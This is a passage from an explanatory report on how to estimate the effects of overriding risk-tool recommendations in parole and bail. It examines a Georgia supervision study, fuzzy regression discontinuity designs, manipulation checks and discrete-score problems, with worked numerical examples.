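Even the comparison within levels is imprecise, because the high level combines scores 6 and 8. Among followed cases, the arrest rate rises from 54.5% at score 5 to 68.1% at score 9, or about 3.4 percentage points per point of score. Suppose the followed cases at the high level were split evenly between scores 6 and 8. If all 570 harsh overrides were at score 8, the right benchmark would be about 3.4 percentage points higher, and the difference would grow from −7.0 to −10.4. If all were at score 6, the difference would shrink to −3.6.

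A true borderline comparison would also use scores 5 and 8, just below the cutoffs, for harsh overrides and scores 6 and 9 for lenient ones. A person at score 6 who goes to specialized supervision is not a borderline case for that level.

The two differences for harsh overrides are hard to explain by supervision alone. If more frequent meetings were preventing arrests, we would expect the larger reduction among people who moved up from standard supervision, whose required meetings rose about sixfold. Their arrests were only 2.7 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce, while arrests were 7.0 points lower where the override left the required meetings unchanged. Smaller caseloads or special programmes could account for some of this, and the samples are too small to prove that the two reductions differ.

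Earlier evidence from Georgia on closer supervision is mixed. Georgia DCS's *Our Research* summarises a 2020 study by Meredith, Hawk and colleagues that linked home visits to fewer arrests and returns to prison among more than 26,000 parolees. *Developing Data Driven Supervision Protocols For Positive Parole Outcomes* (Meredith and Prevost, 2009) tested new supervision procedures on 1,964 parolees. Officers using the procedures had significantly more contact with parolees, but within a year those parolees had significantly more misdemeanour arrests and more returns to prison than the comparison group. Meredith and Prevost suggest that the extra attention may have led officers to start more proceedings to revoke parole.

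### Controls that the override can change

The smallest harsh estimate, −5.2 points, comes from the regression with the most controls. The extra controls describe what happened during supervision, such as broken rules, drug tests, programme attendance and employment. An override can change all of these, so adjusting for them can remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure and make the estimate less reliable.

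Suppose 100 parolees are under standard supervision. Fifty have jobs and a 40% chance of arrest, and fifty have no job and an 80% chance, so 60 are arrested. Strict supervision helps 25 more of them keep a job and changes nothing else. Then 75 have a 40% chance of arrest and 25 have an 80% chance, so 50 are arrested, and the arrest rate falls by 10 points. But comparing employed people under the two kinds of supervision, and then unemployed people, would show no difference, because strict supervision reduces arrests only by raising employment, which this comparison holds fixed.

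Another problem with the Georgia controls is that the records of supervision activities stop at the date of a person's new arrest, as the National Institute of Justice explains. Someone arrested after a month has had less time to attend programmes than someone never arrested, so a low attendance count can be a result of the arrest. Using it in the regression as if it were a cause could bias the estimate in either direction. The last regression also leaves out 227 people.

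Conditions of supervision are safer controls because the parole board sets them at release, so the officer's later choice of level does not affect them. In the regression that includes these conditions but leaves out supervision activities, the harsh difference is −6.6 points. This is the better estimate to rely on, but it still does not compare people with the same score.

### How much hidden difference would explain the result?

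For the comparison within levels, the split into effect and selection bias is

−5.3 = effect + selection bias

The effect is zero if, without the overrides, the harsh group's arrest rate would have been 54.5%, which is 5.3 points (about a tenth) below the 59.8% rate of followed people at the same mix of recommended levels. This gap is slightly larger than the 4.8-point difference between followed people at the high and specialized levels. A hidden difference of only 2 points would make the remaining effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

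Suppose the hidden difference comes from a single trait that the regression leaves out. The bias is then

(share of the harsh group with the trait − share of the followed group with it) × change in the chance of arrest that goes with the trait

A trait that lowers the chance of arrest by 20 percentage points would have to be about 27 points more common in the harsh group, and one that lowers it by only 10 points would have to be 53 points more common. Few personal details that an officer notices would divide the groups so sharply, which counts in the authors' favour. But a policy that assigns supervision by type of offence could easily do so. If such a policy accounted for every harsh override at score 5, the two groups would have no offence types in common, and a 2.7-point difference in arrest rates between the types of offender would be enough to explain the 2.7-point difference there.

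The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. On direction, Assamidanov and Powell assume that officers correctly identified people who were more dangerous than their scores suggested, but the records only partly support this. The table compares the harsh group with the followed group, and the last column shows whether Assamidanov and Powell list the characteristic among the inputs to the score.

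| Characteristic | Harsh override | Followed | Input to the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age at release | 33.0 | 31.9 | Yes |
| Earlier felony arrests | 5.08 | 5.61 | Yes |
| Earlier violent arrests | 1.32 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Earlier violent convictions | 0.49 | 0.29 | No |
| Earlier drug arrests | 1.26 | 1.89 | No |
| Earlier property arrests | 1.88 | 2.18 | No |
| Men | 93% | 86% | No |

The harsh group had a more violent past, but it was older and had fewer arrests overall. The outcome is any new arrest, including one for a drug or property misdemeanour, so a person can be more likely than others to commit a serious assault and still be less likely to be arrested again. The score already takes earlier violent arrests into account, so an officer who moves someone up because of them is counting them twice, and they give no reason to expect more arrests than the score predicts. The score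 does not directly count drug and property arrests, and the harsh group looks safer on both.

The regression results are similar. Adding criminal history moved the harsh estimate from −8.0 to −6.0 points. If the harsh group had been more dangerous based on its record, the adjustment should have moved the estimate further from zero. The whole change could come from mixing recommended levels, since criminal history also reflects a person's score. Adding the conditions of supervision moved the estimate back by about half a point, which fits the authors' argument slightly better. Overall, the recorded facts do not establish the direction of the bias, so they do not support the claim that the true effect is larger than the estimates.

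Other evidence from Georgia casts doubt on the idea that the riskiest people get the strictest supervision. According to a Georgia DCS summary, a 2024 study by Powell, Gunter and colleagues found that higher-risk people were less likely to be in the agency's specialized mental health programme. That programme serves a particular group, and it may select people differently from other specialized supervision.

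If officers can recognise people who are more dangerous than their scores suggest, as the paper assumes, they can presumably also recognise people who are safer and choose them for lighter supervision. This would bias the comparison for lenient overrides too. Suppose that, under the recommended level of supervision, the lenient group's arrest rate would have been 5 points lower than the followed group's. The observed difference of −1.0 would then mean that lighter supervision raised the lenient group's arrest rate by 4 points. Officers' skill would therefore hide harm from lenient overrides, just as it would hide benefits from harsh ones. However, the lenient group had more felony arrests on record (6.24 against 5.61) and more earlier parole revocations, which suggests that it was higher-risk. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain here too, and a difference close to zero does not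 show that lenient overrides are harmless.

### Later versions and a possible replication

A later version of the study, the first chapter of the doctoral dissertation *Essays on Crime and Law* (Assamidanov, 2024), reaches the same conclusion about stricter supervision. Assamidanov's CV lists the paper under a shorter title as work for the academic job market, with no journal publication. Powell works for the Georgia agency that supplied the data. The agency's list of publications, which runs to June 2026, does not include the paper, and Georgia DCS's *Research Agenda* still lists the effect of departing from the risk tool as a question that "needs to be clarified".

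Other researchers could check much of the analysis, because the National Institute of Justice released data on the same parolees for a forecasting competition in 2021. The file covers more than 25,000 people and includes arrest outcomes for the 70% of records that competitors used to build their forecasts. It also lists each person's first risk score and first supervision level, so a researcher can identify every override and compare people with the same score. The data would also show how the harsh overrides at the high level divide between scores 6 and 8, and how many of the people moved up from standard supervision went straight to specialized supervision.

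The file also records the type of offence each person was imprisoned for, with separate categories for sexual and other violent offences. A replication could leave out both groups and test whether harsh overrides are still associated with fewer arrests among property and drug offenders, for whom the policy left officers more choice. If the difference disappeared, the offence policy would probably explain the original result. If it remained, officers' own choices could still have biased it, and the sample might still include high-profile cases that the policy covers but the file does not mark.

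Researchers cannot answer two of the most important questions with the public file alone. The file does not show whether parolees returned to prison during the study, so researchers cannot check whether returns to prison explain the lower number of new arrests. It also has no officer identifier, so a study that used differences between officers would need the agency's internal records and evidence of how the agency assigned parolees to officers within each office.

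## Whose outcomes does a cutoff design measure when officials may override?

A regression discontinuity design compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it, and a person's score alone determines which group they are in. Officials' choices about whom to override therefore cannot bias the comparison, though they can in the Georgia study. But the design estimates the effect of strict decisions only for people whose official would follow the tool's recommendation whatever it was, so it leaves out people whose recommendations were overridden.

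### When the cutoff fixes the decision

Suppose officials always follow the tool. Everyone at or above the cutoff c gets the strict decision, and everyone below it gets the mild one, so records show Y(1) above the cutoff and Y(0) below it. No score has people under both decisions. Researchers therefore compare the average outcomes that the two sides approach as scores get closer to c:

jump in outcomes = (limit of E[Y | S = s] from above c) − (limit of E[Y | S = s] from below c)

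Imbens and Lemieux (2007), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, explain when this jump equals an effect. The main assumption is *continuity*, which means that the averages of Y(0) and Y(1) change smoothly with the score. Rearrest can rise steadily as scores rise, but nothing except the decision may make it leap at the cutoff. The limit from below then equals E[Y(0) | S = c], the limit from above equals E[Y(1) | S = c], and

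jump in outcomes = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c]

Researchers call this a *sharp* design. Elections are a standard example, because nobody can override the count. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2023) compares US Senate races that Democrats narrowly won with races they narrowly lost. In a later election, the party averaged 53.2% of the vote after narrow wins and 44.1% after narrow losses, a difference of 9.2 points. Fitting a line to the results on each side and measuring the gap between the lines at the cutoff gives an estimate of 7.4 points.

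### When officials may override

Most cutoffs in criminal justice change only the recommendation. The share of people who get the strict decision jumps at the cutoff, but not from 0 to 100%, which researchers call a *fuzzy* design. Imbens and Lemieux give the example of a college that used a score to sort applicants into financial aid groups but also considered essays and letters of recommendation. Applicants just above a cutoff had a better chance of a large offer but weren't guaranteed one.

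D(0) is the decision an official would make in a case if the tool recommended the mild action, and D(1) is the decision if it recommended the strict one. *Distributional Discontinuity Design* (2026) classifies cases near a cutoff by the decisions they would get on each side of it. The table applies this classification to overrides.

| Type | D(0) | D(1) | In the file just below the cutoff | In the file just above the cutoff |
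|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Mild | Strict | Followed | Followed |
| Always-taker | Strict | Strict | Harsh override | Followed |
| Never-taker | Mild | Mild | Followed | Lenient override |
| Defier | Strict | Mild | Harsh override | Lenient override |

A case's type depends on the official as well as the defendant. The same person can be a complier before one judge and an always-taker before another.

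To estimate an effect, researchers assume that average potential outcomes and the share of each type change smoothly at the cutoff. They also assume that there are no defiers, people whom an official treats more leniently because the tool recommended strictness, and that the recommendation affects rearrest only through the official's decision.

Let a, n and k be the shares of always-takers, never-takers and compliers at the cutoff. The average outcomes on the two sides are

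just above: a × E[Y(1) | always-taker] + n × E[Y(0) | never-taker] + k × E[Y(1) | complier]

just below: a × E[Y(1) | always-taker] + n × E[Y(0) | never-taker] + k × E[Y(0) | complier]

The terms for always-takers and never-takers are the same in both lines, so subtracting removes them. The jump in outcomes is k times the average effect on compliers. Officials make strict decisions for a share a + k just above the cutoff and a share a just below it, so the jump in strict decisions is k. Dividing one jump by the other gives

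E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier, S = c] = jump in outcomes / jump in the share of strict decisions

Hahn, Todd and Van der Klaauw (2001) first formalized both the sharp and the fuzzy design this way in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects with a Regression‐Discontinuity Design*.

The estimate therefore contains no overridden cases, because every override next to the cutoff involves an always-taker or a never-taker, and the subtraction removes both groups. A harsh override just below the cutoff has R = 0 and D = 1, so D(0) = 1. If there are no defiers, D(1) must also be 1, which makes the person an always-taker. A lenient override just above the cutoff has R = 1 and D = 0, so D(1) = 0. If there are no defiers, D(0) must also be 0, which makes the person a never-taker.

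The estimate also leaves out some cases in which the official's decision matched the tool's recommendation. An always-taker just above the cutoff gets the strict decision that the tool recommends, but would have got it with a score just below the cutoff too. The file records that the official and the tool agreed, but not whether the official deferred to the tool.

### A worked example

Suppose parole officers choose strict supervision for 15% of people just below a cutoff and 75% of people just above it. Within a year, 52% of those just below and 49% of those just above have a new arrest. Always-takers make up 15% of people at the cutoff, never-takers 25% and compliers the remaining 60%. The effect of strict supervision on compliers is

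(49 − 52) / (0.75 − 0.15) = −3 / 0.60 = −5 percentage points

These shares are realistic. In the Georgia study, officers moved 17% of parolees with a score of 5 to stricter supervision than the tool recommended. They placed about 79% of parolees with scores of 6 and 8 at the high level or above. If the 79% figure also holds for score 6 alone, about 60% of the people around the lower Georgia cutoff are compliers.

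The 5-point reduction is useful to an agency thinking of moving its cutoff. If it raised the cutoff by one point, and officers responded to the new recommendations as they did to the old ones, officers would move 60 of every 100 people at that score to standard supervision, and about 3 more of those 100 would be arrested.

A ban on overrides would require officers to move the 15 always-takers per 100 just below the cutoff to standard supervision, and the 25 never-takers per 100 just above it to strict supervision. The compliers' supervision would not change, so researchers cannot predict the ban's effect from an estimate of the effect on compliers.

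Suppose 45% of the people with harsh overrides have a new arrest. This is their average Y(1), and the design does not identify their average Y(0). The overrides reduced their arrest rate by 55 points if all of them would have been arrested under standard supervision, and raised it by 45 points if none would have been. Without further assumptions, the average effect of a harsh override can lie anywhere from −55 to +45 points, even if researchers know the effect on compliers exactly.

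The same applies to lenient overrides. If 55% of the people who receive them have a new arrest, the effect of moving them to standard supervision lies between −45 and +55 points. A ban on overrides could therefore lead to anywhere from 6.75 fewer to 8.25 more arrests per 100 people just below the cutoff, and from 13.75 fewer to 11.25 more per 100 just above it.

Even the effect on compliers is hard to estimate precisely. With 1,000 people on each side of the cutoff, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point reduction would run from about −12 to +2 points. The estimate divides the jump in outcomes by the share of compliers, which magnifies any error in the jump, so the interval widens as compliers become rarer. Kowalska, van de Wiel and van der Pas (2024), in *Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff*, warn that estimates become unstable when few people are compliers,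 and they suggest 20% as a default minimum in medical studies. At one city's cutoff, the release rate falls by 14 points, so only about 14% of defendants there are compliers. With the same sample size and arrest rates as in the example, a 14% share would give a margin of error of about 31 points.

### What happens if the assumptions fail

Defiers are probably rare, but they can exist. If the tool recommended detention, a defence lawyer might find the defendant a place in a treatment programme, and the judge might then order release. If the tool recommended release, the lawyer might prepare less and the judge might order detention. If 5% of the people in the example were defiers, they would account for a third of the harsh overrides and a fifth of the lenient ones. The estimate would then include their effect with the wrong sign.

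The recommendation might also affect outcomes directly. *Effect Identification and Unit Categorization in the Multi-Score Regression Discontinuity Design* (Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by writing each potential outcome as Y(T, D), where T is the rule's recommendation and D is the actual decision. The usual fuzzy design requires Y(0, D) = Y(1, D). That equality fails if an officer keeps someone on standard supervision against a strict recommendation but then reports that person's lapses more readily. Suppose this raises the never-takers' arrest rate just above the cutoff by 2 points. The increase adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points to the jump in outcomes, so the true effect on compliers is (−3 − 0.5) / 0.60, or about −5.8 points instead of −5.

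The continuity assumption fails if officers change scores to move particular people across the cutoff. Researchers can check some consequences of these assumptions in the data, as Arai, Hsu and colleagues do in *Testing identifying assumptions in fuzzy regression discontinuity designs*.

### Comparing overridden people with compliers

Although the estimate leaves out overridden people, the records still show what happened to them. Together with the assumptions above, those records reveal the compliers' arrest rates under both kinds of supervision. People with harsh overrides just below the cutoff supply the always-takers' rate (45%), and people with lenient overrides just above it supply the never-takers' rate (55%). Subtracting their contributions from the overall rate on each side gives

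compliers under standard supervision: (52 − 0.15 × 45 − 0.25 × 55) / 0.60 = 52.5%

compliers under strict supervision: (49 − 0.15 × 45 − 0.25 × 55) / 0.60 = 47.5%

Under strict supervision, people with harsh overrides have an arrest rate 2.5 percentage points lower than compliers. Under standard supervision, people with lenient overrides have a rate 2.5 points higher than compliers. Officers may be misjudging risk, choosing safer people for strict supervision and riskier people for leniency. But the people with harsh overrides might instead have been very dangerous and responded unusually well to strict supervision. Their arrest rate under standard supervision, which is missing, would distinguish these explanations.

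If people with harsh overrides would have had the same arrest rate under standard supervision as compliers, 52.5%, then the overrides reduced their arrest rate by 7.5 points, to 45%. If instead strict supervision had the same effect on them as on compliers, the reduction was 5 points, and their rate under standard supervision would have been 50%. Both assumptions cannot be true here, because that rate cannot be both 52.5% and 50%. Under the corresponding assumptions for lenient overrides, those overrides increased the arrest rate by 7.5 and 5 points, respectively.

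Bertanha and Imbens (2020), in *External Validity in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs*, propose a test of whether compliers resemble always-takers and never-takers. They check whether always-takers have the same outcomes as compliers who got the treatment, and whether never-takers have the same outcomes as compliers who did not. If both are true, average outcomes among people who received the same decision should not jump at the cutoff. The table applies this test to the example.

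| Decision | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict supervision | 45.0% (always-takers only) | 47.0% (always-takers and compliers) | +2.0 |
| Standard supervision | 53.2% (never-takers and compliers) | 55.0% (never-takers only) | +1.8 |

The jumps show that the types differ, but researchers could easily miss differences this small. With 1,000 people on each side, only 150 would have harsh overrides, and the standard error of the jump under strict supervision would be about 4.5 points. Finding no jump in such a sample is weak evidence that overridden people resemble compliers.

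Even in a very large sample, passing the test would not establish the effect of a harsh override. The test compares always-takers with compliers under strict supervision, but that effect also depends on how always-takers would have behaved under standard supervision. The two groups can have the same arrest rate under strict supervision and very different rates under standard supervision.

*The State of Applied Econometrics* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) describes a related test from the economist Joshua Angrist. It checks whether the difference in average outcomes between always-takers and never-takers equals the effect on compliers. In the example, the difference is 45 − 55 = −10 points and the effect is −5, so the types again appear to differ.

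In the same table, a borderline comparison just below the cutoff would give an effect of −8.2 points, since the arrest rate is 45.0% for people with harsh overrides and 53.2% for people whose recommendations officers followed. That would be the correct effect if officers' choice of whom to override were unrelated to people's potential outcomes. But in that case the fuzzy design would also give −8.2, and it gives −5. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore evidence of selection, provided the fuzzy design's own assumptions hold. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in a survey also titled *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, note that researchers seldom assume such independence near a cutoff because the assumption is strong.

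For pretrial detention, the comparison with compliers can test a judge's skill. Suppose a judge detains 15% of defendants just below a cutoff and 75% just above it, and that defendants in jail cannot miss court or be arrested for a new offense outside. Pretrial misconduct falls from 15 cases per 100 defendants just below the cutoff to 3 just above it. The effect of detention on compliers is −12 / 0.60 = −20 percentage points, so 20% of them would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Just above the cutoff, the judge releases 25 of every 100 defendants against the recommendation, and 3 of those 25, or 12%, miss court or are arrested again. The judge therefore chooses safer people for lenient overrides than the compliers who are jailed at about the same score. Harsh overrides can't be checked this way, because the judge detains always-takers on both sides of the cutoff and we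 never see how they would behave if released.

### Narrowing the range for overridden people

Researchers can narrow the range of −55 to +45 points by adding assumptions about the missing arrest rate. The table lists several of these assumptions for the people with harsh overrides in the parole example.

| Assumption | Arrest rate under standard supervision | Effect of the harsh override |
|---|---|---|
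| None | 0 to 100% | −55 to +45 |
| Strict supervision never causes an arrest | 45 to 100% | −55 to 0 |
| They are at least as risky as compliers | 52.5 to 100% | −55 to −7.5 |
| They are no riskier than compliers | 0 to 52.5% | −7.5 to +45 |
| Their risk is within 10 points of compliers' | 42.5 to 62.5% | −17.5 to +2.5 |

The assumption that overridden people are at least as risky as compliers resembles the Georgia study's assumption that officers single out dangerous people for strict supervision. If overridden people are at least that risky, harsh overrides in the example reduce arrests by at least 7.5 points. But the opposite assumption is also possible, and under it harsh overrides could have either a modest benefit or a large harm, so the conclusion depends mostly on which assumption is right.

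Observed outcomes can offer some guidance on how the types rank. *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) uses an assumption about how their average outcomes rank, and checks it in a study of immigrants whose citizenship applications went to a vote. Some immigrants who narrowly lost the vote gained citizenship anyway. These always-takers had almost the highest average outcome of any group in the data, which suggests that they would rank above compliers. In the parole example, always-takers have a lower arrest rate under strict supervision than compliers do. This makes it less plausible that always-takers are the riskier group, although the ranking could differ under standard supervision.

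Recorded characteristics can also help, because the subtraction that gives compliers' arrest rates works for any characteristic in the file. Suppose 29% of everyone at the cutoff has a previous violent conviction, including 60% of always-takers and 20% of never-takers. The share among compliers is then (29 − 0.15 × 60 − 0.25 × 20) / 0.60 = 25%. Always-takers are more than twice as likely as compliers to have such a conviction, so the average effect on compliers may be a poor guide to the effect on always-takers.

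Athey and Imbens describe a method by Angrist and Iván Fernández-Val that adjusts for such differences. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment has the same average effect on compliers, always-takers and never-takers. Suppose strict supervision reduces arrests by 14 points among compliers with a violent conviction and by 2 points among those without one. The average over compliers is 0.25 × (−14) + 0.75 × (−2) = −5, as before. For people with harsh overrides, it is

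0.60 × (−14) + 0.40 × (−2) = −9.2 points

The assumption behind this estimate fails if officers choose people for strict supervision because of facts missing from the file, such as unstable housing or a supportive employer, that also predict how well those people will respond.

A more ambitious approach abandons the cutoff and compares people who received the strict decision with people who did not but have the same recorded characteristics. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (Martinenghi, 2026) does this for defendants in New South Wales, Australia, where officials can refuse legal aid to someone who meets the income limit or grant it to someone who does not. Martinenghi tried a fuzzy design at the income limit but could not produce a credible estimate, partly because applicants seemed to be sorting themselves around the limit.

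Martinenghi then used a machine learning method to compare applicants on more than 70 facts from the application form. Refusing aid reduced the chance of going to jail by an estimated 8.1 percentage points, apparently because most refused applicants hired private lawyers. The estimate covers all applicants, including those for whom officials departed from the income limit. It is reliable only if the file contains everything relevant that officials used to decide. That is fairly plausible when officials decide from a form, but much less so when a judge or parole officer has met the person.

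### Using more than one cutoff

Some tools apply different cutoffs to different groups. Virginia's cutoff for detention depends on the charge, so two defendants with a score of 7 can get opposite recommendations. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues, 2018) uses such differences to estimate effects at scores away from a cutoff.

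Their example is a student loan programme in Colombia. Students qualified by their position in a national exam, where a lower number is better. One group needed a position of 850 or better, while a later group needed 571 or better. Among students at position 650, only those in the first group qualified. Of these, 75.6% went on to higher education, compared with 70.6% of those in the second group.

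The two groups also differed in other ways. At position 850, without loans, 52.5% of the first group and 66.7% of the second enrolled, a gap of 14.2 points. Cattaneo and colleagues assume that this gap would have been the same at position 650 if neither group had qualified. The second group's rate there was 70.6%, so the first group's rate without loans would have been 70.6 − 14.2 = 56.4%. This implies that the loans raised the first group's enrolment by about 19 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34 points). At the 850 cutoff, the estimate was about 14 points.

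For Virginia, the equivalent assumption is that if everyone were released, the gap in pretrial misconduct between people facing different charges would be the same at every score between the two cutoffs. This could fail if, for example, a high score predicts missed court dates better for people facing theft charges than for people facing violent charges. Researchers can check whether the gap is stable at lower scores, where the tool recommends release for both groups, but not at the scores where they need the assumption.

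This method estimates effects at more scores, but not for people whose recommendations were overridden. Its fuzzy version assumes that nobody below a cutoff gets the treatment, which here means no harsh overrides. The estimate then covers people who get the strict decision when the tool recommends it, but not those who get lenient overrides. *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024), which calculates ranges for effects away from a cutoff, makes the same assumption in its fuzzy version. The assumption suits financial aid, because a student below the cutoff cannot get an offer, while one above it can decline. But judges can detain people with any score, and nearly all federal probation overrides are harsh.

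If supervision has several levels and people do not always receive the level they qualify for, the jump in outcomes at one cutoff can mix the effects of different changes in supervision. At a cutoff between moderate and high supervision, one parolee might move up one level and another two. Bertanha (2016), in *Regression Discontinuity Design with Many Thresholds*, studies settings where each cutoff makes people eligible for a different treatment, such as Romanian high schools, which have nearly 2,000 admission cutoffs between them. Bertanha proves that when people do not always take the treatment they qualify for, researchers cannot separate the effects unless they assume that the effects follow a formula with a limited number of unknowns. The result then depends partly on whether they chose the right formula.

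A cutoff that removes officials' discretion on one side could reveal more about overrides. In Louisiana, a high risk score now bars prisoners from parole, but the board can still grant or refuse parole to those with lower scores. The compliers at such a cutoff are people just above it whom the board would release if it were free to choose, because the rule keeps them in prison. They include would-be lenient overrides, people whom the board would have released even against a recommendation to refuse parole. A regression discontinuity design there would estimate the effect of refusing parole on the compliers as a group, but it could not separate the would-be overrides from people whom the board would have refused on such a recommendation.

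## When can a score cutoff be trusted as a natural experiment?

Narrow winners and losers of a close election are probably much alike, but there is more reason to doubt that people just above and just below a risk score cutoff are comparable. The staff who handle a case often fill in the assessment themselves, most scales have few values, and agencies tend to attach several rules to the same score. Researchers can check for most of these problems, but a study that passes the checks can still be wrong.

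### Staff who move the score

One of the officers Riley interviewed changed answers about employment or drug history when a defendant was close to a cutoff. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) defines manipulation as a difference between the recorded score and the underlying score, which for a risk tool is the score honest answers would give. Manipulation does not always bias the results.

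Suppose 1,000 parolees have a true score of 5, another 1,000 have a true score of 6, and strict supervision starts at 6. Half of each group will have a new arrest, whether or not they are strictly supervised. Officers record a 6 for 100 of the people whose true score is 5, choosing people with an 80% chance of arrest. The arrest rate at 5 falls to 46.7% and the rate at 6 rises to 52.7%, so strict supervision appears to raise the arrest rate by 6 percentage points. If the officers had chosen the 100 at random, both rates would have stayed at 50%.

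The usual check is a *density test*, which looks for a sudden change in the number of people at the cutoff. In the example, the test would detect the manipulation from the counts of 1,100 people at 6 and 900 at 5. The simplest version treats each case near the cutoff as a coin toss. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* applies this version to 100 municipalities near an electoral cutoff, 53 of them on one side. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 62% of the time, so the test finds no sign of manipulation. But with only 100 cases, the test can miss substantial manipulation. If officers moved 10 of the 50 people on one side of a cutoff to the other, the resulting 60 to 40 split would fall just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

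The density test can't detect manipulation that moves equal numbers of people in both directions, however large the sample. Suppose the officers also record 100 of the people who truly score 6 as 5, choosing people with a 20% chance of arrest. Each score again has 1,000 people, so the test finds nothing, but the arrest rates are now 44% and 56%, which doubles the false effect to 12 points.

A density test can also suggest manipulation where there was none. In Kentucky's tool, a pending case adds 7 points and every other item adds 1 to 3, so some totals are easier to reach than others and the counts can be uneven even if no one manipulated the scores. Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, note that most density tests assume a continuous score. They propose dividing the cases on each side of the cutoff into nine slices of set sizes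 and comparing where the slices fall, but a ten-point scale has too few values for this.

Researchers can also compare people on either side of the cutoff on facts that staff cannot easily change, such as age and sex. This would miss officers who choose whose scores to change based on something the file omits, like unstable housing. Recalculating a sample of scores from court records is a stronger check. It works for previous convictions and pending charges, but less well for drug abuse or employment, where an honest officer may have to use judgement.

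### A scale with few values

The continuity assumption concerns scores ever closer to the cutoff, but on a ten-point scale nobody is closer than one point. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* therefore recommends first counting how many different scores occur in the data. College grade averages, one of its examples, change in steps of 0.01 and so provide many values near the cutoff, whereas Georgia's parole score has ten values in total.

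Suppose a ten-point tool recommends strict supervision for scores of 6 and above, and officials always follow it. Under standard supervision, the arrest rate is 44% at score 3, 49% at 4 and 54% at 5. Under strict supervision, it is 56% at 6. To find the effect at 6, a researcher needs the rate those people would have had under standard supervision. Extending a straight line through the lower scores gives 59%, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the line stays straight up to 6, which can't be checked because nobody with that score was under standard supervision.

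| Assumed rise in arrests from score 5 to score 6 under standard supervision | Arrest rate at 6 under standard supervision | Effect of strict supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 55% | +1 |
| 5 points, as between the lower scores | 59% | −3 |
| 9 points | 63% | −7 |

A larger sample would measure the observed rates more exactly without helping to choose between these rows. Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, show that if the curve can take any shape between the two scores nearest the cutoff, every possible effect remains compatible with the data. Their solution is to limit how sharply the curve can bend. The researcher chooses S, the furthest the curve may stray from a straight line between neighbouring scores, and the limit on its second derivative (the rate at which its slope changes) is then

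K = 8S

If S is half a percentage point, K is 4, so the next rise may differ from the last one by up to 4 points. This gives the range in the table, from −7 to +1. If S is a quarter of a point, the range is −5 to −1, and strict supervision appears to reduce arrests. The conclusion depends on a quarter-point difference in S, which describes curvature between scores that nobody has.

Data can show that K, the assumed limit on curvature, is too small, but they cannot show that it is large enough. Kolesár and Rothe therefore recommend reporting results for several values of K. The method in *PLRD* (2025) estimates the curvature from the data, but its formal guarantee does not cover scores that take only a few values unless the researcher commits to a curvature limit.

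Economists often dealt with this problem by *clustering*, which treats everyone with the same score as one group when calculating the margin of error. Kolesár and Rothe tested clustering on the wages of American men by pretending that a treatment began at age 40. The true effect was zero, so a 95% confidence interval should have included zero in 95% of samples. When they used only ages near 40, the clustered intervals included zero in as few as 58% of samples. A study of a risk tool that clusters by score can therefore make its result look much more certain than it is.

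Another approach is to treat people who score 5 and 6 as if a lottery had separated them. Cattaneo and Titiunik's *Regression Discontinuity Designs* recommends this *local randomization* only where recorded characteristics are similar on both sides of the cutoff. In the example, this would mean comparing 54% with 56% and concluding that strict supervision raises arrests by 2 percentage points. The lottery assumption is hard to defend with a good risk tool, because the tool is designed to give riskier people higher scores.

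*Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) bases the natural experiment on random error in the score. If two officers scoring the same person would sometimes disagree by a point, chance helps determine who crosses the cutoff. Researchers would need to measure how often officers disagree, for instance by having pairs of them score the same people independently.

### Several changes at the same score

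Agencies often change more than one thing at a cutoff. Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania with scores from 0 to 18 and three risk categories. Judges see "Additional Information" for people in the low and high categories and "NA" for those in the middle. Elsewhere, a cutoff may bring a new risk label, a recommendation and a supervisor's review at once.

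If a label and a recommendation change at the same score, a fuzzy design can still estimate how the judge's decision affects rearrest, as long as both affect rearrest only through that decision. But it can't show how much of the change in decisions came from the recommendation. If the high-risk label also brings drug treatment, even the estimated effect of the decision is wrong, because it includes the effect of treatment.

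Reading the agency's rules and comparing people's characteristics across the cutoff can reveal such changes. No statistical adjustment can separate two changes that always occur together. But if one began earlier than the other, researchers can use a *difference-in-discontinuities* design:

effect of the later change = jump at the cutoff after the reform − jump at the cutoff before it

The main assumption of a difference-in-discontinuities design is that everything else that changes at the cutoff has the same effect in both periods. Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki (2024) set out the theory in *Difference-in-Discontinuities* using Italian towns, where mayors' pay already changed at a population cutoff when the government introduced different budget rules at the same cutoff. Subtracting the earlier jump in outcomes removes the effect of pay if that effect stayed constant. The result is the effect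 of the budget rules in towns with the higher pay, which may differ from their effect in towns with the lower pay.

Picchetti and colleagues suggest testing the assumption by measuring the jump in several periods before the reform. If the jump was already changing, that is evidence against it. If the effect of the older change could have shifted by up to c points, the reform's true effect could be up to c points above or below the estimate. The method can also reduce errors from a badly fitted curve, because any error that is the same in both periods cancels out.

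### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, applies this design to about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. A pretrial officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, described the case and could mention the risk level. The judge heard "low" (0 to 5 points), "moderate" (6 to 13) or "high" (14 to 24), but not the score, and made the decision in a few minutes.

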